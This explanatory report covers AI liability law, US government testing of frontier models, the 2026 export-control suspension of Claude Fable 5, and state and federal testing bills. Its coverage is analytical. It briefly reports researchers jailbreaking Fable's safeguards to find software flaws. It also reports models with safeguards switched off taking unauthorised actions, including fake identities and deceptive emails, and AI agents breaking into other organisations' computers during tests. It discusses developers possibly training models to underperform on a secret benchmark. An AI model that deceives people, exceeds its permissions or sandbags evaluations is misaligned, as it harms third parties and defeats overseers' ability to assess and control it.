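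To get compensation, she would have to sue under discrimination law. Under European law, once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a court may count the employer's silence against it. An explanation of the software's role could help her start gathering evidence.

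The EU's revised Product Liability Directive helps people physically injured by AI. It expressly treats software as a product, and it covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

Suppose Ferrario's hospital software wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient suffers lasting harm. If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over evidence, including test results. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, or if the software did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, possibly one in the AI Act. If the software is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a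 defect was likely. The developer is also liable for defects in its later updates, even if the software was safe when it was first sold.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, and it covers lost earnings only when they result from such harm, so the rejected applicant cannot use it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases like hers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

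## US government tests of frontier models and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

US federal law does not require anyone to test a frontier model before its release. Since 2024 some developers have agreed to let the government test their models, but the testers cannot stop a release. In June 2026, however, the government used an export law to force Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release.

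### How federal testing grew

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their major new models before and after release.

The Trump administration changed the institute's mission but kept the testing. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that the old institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. FedScoop reported that its main job appeared "more or less the same". MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities.

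On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, some in classified settings, and allow experts from other agencies to take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

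CAISI looks mainly for dangers to national security, among which Davis Wright Tremaine lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, testers learn little about whether it could, so developers may give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none. Testers can then examine the safeguards separately. The developer receives the results and decides what to change.

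Testing without safeguards can itself be dangerous. During tests in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off key safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

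CAISI's independence has also come into question. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left the post of director after four days, reportedly under pressure, and Chris Fall replaced him. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence". In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Closer political supervision could make it harder for testers to deliver a result the White House dislikes.

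### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. The White House drafted an executive order in response, but President Trump declined to sign it because he worried it would stifle innovation. Less than two weeks later he signed a revised version, which cut the government's maximum time with a new model before release from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

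The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a review in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above the threshold. If so, it is a "covered frontier model".
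3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not count as covered. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

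Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The order therefore does not let officials block a model, even if they find something alarming on the last day of the review. Developers don't have to submit a model, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted partner status.

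### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The agencies had 60 days to design this review. Anthropic released its next models after seven.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of organisations, which used it for defending computer systems.

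According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop every foreign national from using either model unless it obtained an export licence. The ban applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for all customers.

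The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic later said the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models and develops its own. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, but Fable stayed offline. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, he wrote that the negotiations had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

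Meanwhile, Anthropic trained an additional filter to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and that its researchers agreed both were extremely strong. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers could use Fable again the next day.

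### Two accounts of the danger

The government's brief account cited national security. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick said afterwards that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is surprising because an order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any approval requirement.

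Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could produce the code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such techniques. It said developers could hardly release any new models if one narrow weakness were enough to justify a recall.

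The two sides seem to have disagreed about what a safeguard has to achieve, and as with Epic's sepsis model, the choice of measure could decide the result. Fable failed if a safeguard must be impossible to get around, but every other model would fail that test too. At least by Anthropic's account, Fable passed if the requirement is only that getting around the safeguard gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

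The government had a reasonable case for caution. Only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, so a small gap in them might be the first sign of a larger one. Officials who learn of a possible gap cannot wait months for a careful study, because attackers could exploit it in the meantime. The suspension was also reversible. But it took Mythos away from organisations that were using it for defence, and the government has not published evidence that the gap was dangerous.

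Outsiders would also have trouble judging the repair. Anthropic said the new filter stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, while CyberScoop reported 99.9 percent. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 69 attempts, or in 693 attempts if the chance is 0.1 percent.

The example shows that a percentage means little unless the standard also specifies how many attempts to allow and what counts as a harmful answer. These figures don't estimate the real risk, because repeated attempts are not independent, Anthropic monitors for them, and it says that an answer that gets past the safeguards may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

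No such standard existed, but Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The standard would score a technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. However, the developers writing the standard would also be judged by it, and somebody still has to decide what score justifies taking a model away from its users.

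### Using export law to recall a model

Export controls require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national may count as an export. The Commerce Department sometimes sends a company a private letter saying that the company needs a licence for a particular kind of sale. It has often used these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

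Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

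Both grounds are open to challenge:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces).
- Fable's users never received a copy of the model. They sent requests to it over the internet. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that this kind of remote access to software is not an export.
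- The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere.

Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

Anthropic had few ways to contest the letter. The 2018 Act largely exempts decisions made under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. Export regulations allow appeals against some decisions, but these go to an under secretary in the same department, and Lutnick himself had signed this letter. A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their legal powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued because it had employees in Canada, and this was one of its arguments. The government lifted the controls within days, and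 courts often dismiss a case once there is no order left to overturn, so the legal question may stay unresolved.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. This secrecy made the order even harder to challenge. By contrast, when California barred Waymo from its freeways, the state publicly explained the hazard and what Waymo had to show before it could return.

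Because the government did not publish its reasons, people also suspected it of holding a grudge. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute with the company. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, which weakens this suspicion somewhat. But Anthropic received a legal order rather than a request, and nobody outside the government can say whether the evidence justified the difference.

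Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a process that Congress has written into law and that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The law could still allow for emergencies. For example, officials could suspend a model at once but have to give the developer their evidence within three days and defend the suspension within two weeks before a judge, who could hear classified evidence in private. Fable's suspension lasted 18 days, so under such a rule Anthropic would have had a hearing before the suspension ended.

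### A framework that only some companies have seen

The review that the June order called for was ready by early August. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, officials discussed the review with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

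The public's information comes from leaks. Nolan describes a framework for closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although a person familiar with the discussions said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers would submit a nearly finished version for a review of up to 30 days. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that limited even the developer's staff. This could be valuable because companies often use a model internally before release, when few rules apply.

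The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This gap is serious because testing before release is especially important for these models. The government could make Anthropic switch Fable off because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA.

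In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could let those companies influence the rules and entrench their own models. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation.

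Large companies can schedule a release around the review, an advantage over start-ups, which cannot plan for rules they have never seen. Large companies may also be able to tell customers that the government has examined their models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source companies were largely excluded from the discussions, though Forlini found that several smaller companies attended the August meeting. Developers of open-weight models might also gain, because they can release a model without waiting for a review.

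The argument for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark itself. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them so that it would not be covered. Foreign intelligence services could learn from the questions which attacks worry the NSA most. ARI and its co-signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for security reasons.

An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing who conducts the review, how long it lasts, what a finding can lead to, or how a developer can dispute it. The government's testing centre already publishes some of its methods. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its users.

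### The White House Accord

During the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. On 29 September, Trump and six companies responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

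The Accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but does not specify what they might require.

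The Accord contained no deadlines. A government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines.

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
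| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are a sensible response to the summer's break-ins. An outside auditor with full access to a company could also notice problems that CAISI's tests of a single model would miss, such as the company ignoring a warning from its own staff.

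The weak point is that each company writes its own minimum standards, so a company with low standards could pass its audit easily. Those standards are due a month after the companies must hire their auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The published commitments also do not say whether the auditors will report to the public, whereas New York City requires employers to publish their audits of hiring software. Nor do the commitments say what happens if a company misses a deadline.

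### Whether a company can refuse

The federal arrangements differ in what a bad result can lead to.

| Arrangement | Can the company decline? | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Yes | Advice to the developer |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Yes | The order specifies nothing |
| Export-control letter | No | Loss of access until the government grants a licence or withdraws the letter |
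| White House Accord | Yes | Nothing specified, though the White House could criticise the company |

The testing is formally voluntary and only the export letter is compulsory, but in practice a developer has to consider them together. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users, who had been expecting a general release. On 8 July the press reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the general release followed the next day.

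The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this is effectively a licensing system. The think tank fears that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or give one political party early access. It is a frequent critic of Trump, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, has also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions but require disclosure and court review.

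It may be wrong to call this arrangement licensing. OpenAI said a limited release was the best route to a broad one, and it may have wanted the government's help in finding problems. Also, no large developer has publicly refused a request, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. But companies have good reason not to refuse. Anthropic let the government test Fable before release, and the model was still suspended for 18 days. A developer that refused to cooperate could hardly expect gentler treatment.

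Under a licensing statute, a developer would normally know what it had to prove, when to expect an answer and where to appeal. Developers now face a similar risk of losing a product, but without those protections, and the public cannot count on a test taking place. Bills before Congress would replace some of the current arrangement with binding rules.

### People outside the tests

Federal tests mostly address one of the four questions, what a model can do, and look mainly for a few catastrophic abilities. They could protect many people who never use AI, such as patients in a hospital that hackers might otherwise shut down. But a model could pass all of them and still rank job applicants unfairly or encourage a teenager to rely on it for emotional support.

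The government showed in June that it can stop a model, but that control came from export law and works only while a company hosts the model itself. People who had no say in the decision also lost access. A Canadian programmer lost it because of her nationality, and an American programmer lost it too because Anthropic could not tell them apart.

Domino and Weedon argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that the debate about Fable focused on the model's abilities and the threshold for acting, and sidelined questions of rights, accountability and remedy. The June order supports this argument because, under section 5(c), it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If testers overlook a dangerous ability and an AI agent later breaks into a small company's computers, the order does not entitle that company to compensation or even to see the test results. The company would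 have to sue the developer under ordinary law, and the most useful evidence might be classified.

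## State disclosure laws for frontier developers and the bills that would add outside testing

Three states have laws requiring frontier developers to disclose how they manage the most serious risks. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a closely related law, SB 315. None of the three requires a state official to test or approve a model before its release. In late 2026, members of Congress proposed three bills that would add outside testing.

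### What developers must publish and report

The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, defined as those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

The laws address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside the definition, because each person's harm would be a separate incident.

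A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and addresses these risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The public cannot see these summaries.

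| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework and release reports | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None of its own |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count some kinds of events as incidents only if they cause actual harm. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI agent broke out of a test and copied another company's files, its developer would probably not have to report it.

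California's whistleblower protections matter because employees may be the only people who know that a published report is wrong. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

### Companies that write their own rules

SB 53 makes a large developer follow its framework, but the law sets no risk limit of its own, so the developer decides what the framework permits. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that helps more than 10 percent of novices complete a laboratory procedure for growing a virus. Its next model helps 14 percent. If the company releases the model, it breaks its own rule and can be fined. It could instead raise the limit to 20 percent, publish the change with a justification within 30 days,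 and release the model lawfully.

Publishing the framework still gives outsiders something to check a developer's conduct against. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public, but a company that writes its own rules can also word them vaguely and then choose the interpretation that suits it.

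The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest "large" developer.

Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. An auditor with access to internal records can find a broken promise that a watchdog group would miss. In the virus example, though, an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework would report that it had kept to its 20 percent limit.

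### The stricter bill that California rejected

California nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, to undergo a yearly outside audit. The attorney general could have sued over harm that a model caused. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the bill would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

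Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He then convened experts, who recommended transparency, outside assessment and whistleblower protections. SB 53 adopted much of this but did not require outside assessment.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several states turned from liability towards transparency after the veto. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would also have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, but Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

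### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 indicators of openness, such as whether they disclose where their training data came from. It does not measure safety. In the 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before, partly because the indicators were tougher and the group of companies was different. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

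The index found companies especially secretive about what happens after release. This is a problem for any law that relies on release reports, because a developer can later train the model further, replace a safety filter, rewrite the hidden instructions or send some requests to a different model.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders could follow such changes at nine companies that sell access to their own models. They scored each company on 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, using public documents and ordinary access to the models. The average score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20. Meta scored lowest, with 8.

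| What an outsider could find | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way to check that the version in use is the one tested | 0 |
| Terms of service that permit independent benchmarking | 3 |

OpenAI's forty-page safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". However, programmers use versions with dates in their names, and the report does not identify which of these OpenAI tested. DeepSeek used one model name for nineteen months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases. A customer who tested the model in the first month would have learned little about the one in use at the end.

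One researcher assigned all the scores, although a co-author then audited the evidence. The study also found no case of a company secretly weakening a safeguard, but it shows that outsiders would have trouble noticing if one did.

The missing link is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a hash, a kind of fingerprint calculated from the files themselves. A tester who records the hash can later confirm that the same version is still running. Abraham and Bucknall would also replace vague legal terms such as "substantial modification" with measurable triggers:

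- a full new evaluation if a model's abilities or its refusals of dangerous requests change by more than a set amount
- updated documentation if its general behaviour drifts
- a logged notice whenever the developer changes a component such as a filter or the hidden instructions.

They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and concede that a company could keep its model's answers steady on a known set of questions while the model changed in other ways. They would therefore rotate the questions or let qualified outsiders ask secret ones. They also want legal protection for researchers who test in good faith, since six of the nine companies have terms that could be used against such researchers.

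### How the federal bills changed in six months

The first serious federal proposal of 2026 was the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft on 4 June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that the override made it worse than no law.

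Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four other sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It still barred states from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have imposed a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

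By early December, the leading bills would no longer override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and two newer bills, the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. FRONTIER may have lost its Republican support by dropping the override, since Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

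| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before internal use and before release | Before release | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Against whose standard | The government's | The government's, as a condition of approval | No binding federal standard; the verifier judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |
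| Power to block | Commerce Secretary can block a release | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

(The details of FRONTIER here and below, other than its treatment of state law, come from the July text.)

MONITOR would be a licensing law in the strict sense, because a developer would need permission for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

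SAFE would give the government more control over how companies develop AI than the other two would. Its testing centre could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or how much goes into building them, and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban AI research carried out entirely by AI. No other system in this comparison faces such a rule; car regulators, for example, test cars but do not limit how quickly Waymo may improve them.

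### Emergency orders under FRONTIER

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to give the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

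The bill would have barred federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. They therefore could not have used export law against a model like Fable 5, at least where the worry was a catastrophe.

Whether Fable would have met the bill's definition is less clear. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, while the researchers at Amazon had found several software flaws and one working demonstration. But Anthropic's main defence, that rival models could find the same flaws, might have helped the company less than it expected, because the definition excludes information already available in similar form only if people can get it from something other than an AI model.

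### Private testers with a government licence

Both MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that examine developers under a government licence. The idea owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that legislators have concentrated on what the rules should be and neglected the institutions that produce and apply them. The institutions Hadfield proposes include a "regulatory market".

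In a regulatory market, the government sets a required result, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private companies to achieve it. Every developer must buy the services of one of these companies. The companies compete to find cheaper and more accurate ways of testing, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fail. Officials don't have to invent the tests themselves, which is attractive when the technology changes faster than the law. Hadfield developed the idea with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

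The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) turns this into a procedure:

1. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan with its tests, its methods for keeping them up to date and the qualifications of its staff.
2. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants the licence if the plan is adequate and the organisation is independent of the AI industry.
3. Each "very large" developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
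4. The verifier sends its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot see a draft first and ask for changes.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

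The verifier has to decide whether a developer's framework is good enough. In the virus example, it could reject the 20 percent limit. This is more demanding than the yearly audit that FRONTIER also requires of somewhat smaller developers, which would establish only whether a company followed its framework.

The bill's standard for the verifier's judgement is hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $40 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 1 in 100, which makes it $100 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish between those two probabilities, so two honest verifiers could disagree.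 The calculation also adds everyone's gains and losses together, although the people who would die in the disaster may never have used the model.

Hadfield's other proposal, made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, is a national register. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large each advanced model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what dangers they know of. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could in effect stop them using a model by suspending its registration. FRONTIER also has a register, but it mainly records names, addresses and owners, which would help officials find the company responsible for a model. Other parts of the bill require reports on risks.

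### Testers whom the developer chooses and pays

A developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. To guard against this, FRONTIER would bar developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and would bar developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, and Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent.

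Even with these rules, verifiers would depend on a few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a similar blueprint, counts roughly five frontier developers. If three verifiers shared them, losing one client could cost a verifier half its income, or all of it. The regulator could weaken the incentive to please clients by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a levy. SAFE calls for government testing, which the Institute suggests might be faster and more independent with so few developers, provided the government has enough staff.

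Supporters of the market answer that bad verifiers will lose their licences. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, wants verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The threat of losing a licence works well when failures are frequent, since a verifier of hiring software, for example, would soon build up a record. But if a careless verifier left its clients with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, there would be a better than even chance of no catastrophe in 60 years (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). Until one happened, the verifier's record would look as good as a careful competitor's. The government would have to judge verifiers on something it can observe more often. It could, for instance, repeat some of their tests or hide a known flaw in a model to see whether they find it.

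In its original form, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI models, and certification would have given the developer a defence against some injury claims. This would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also a much stronger reason to prefer a lenient verifier. If the verifier made a mistake, an injured person could have gone uncompensated.

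### The wait before testing starts

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

FRONTIER could take even longer. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its licence three months later, the largest developers would have a year to hire one, until the end of September 2028. The first report might not arrive until March 2029, and by then developers would have replaced today's models several times.

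Some of this wait is necessary. The EU has just postponed its high-risk rules because the standards and authorities were not ready, and a verifier licensed in a hurry may not know how to test AI systems. A legislature could shorten the wait by starting with existing testers and provisional standards. Like the driverless car bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

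The opposite complaint is that testing will delay useful models, as critics of the FDA have long argued about drugs. It applies most strongly to MONITOR, which would make every covered release wait for approval. FRONTIER's verifiers would examine a company continuously and would hold up a release only if the danger was imminent. Users would get safe models sooner under FRONTIER, but if a model turned out to be unsafe, everyone would be much worse off than under MONITOR.

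### Whether small companies would bear the burden

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that it will crush start-ups. The thresholds make this unlikely. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $140 million for the training alone. (Newer chips would be cheaper per operation.) FRONTIER's heavier duties begin much higher:

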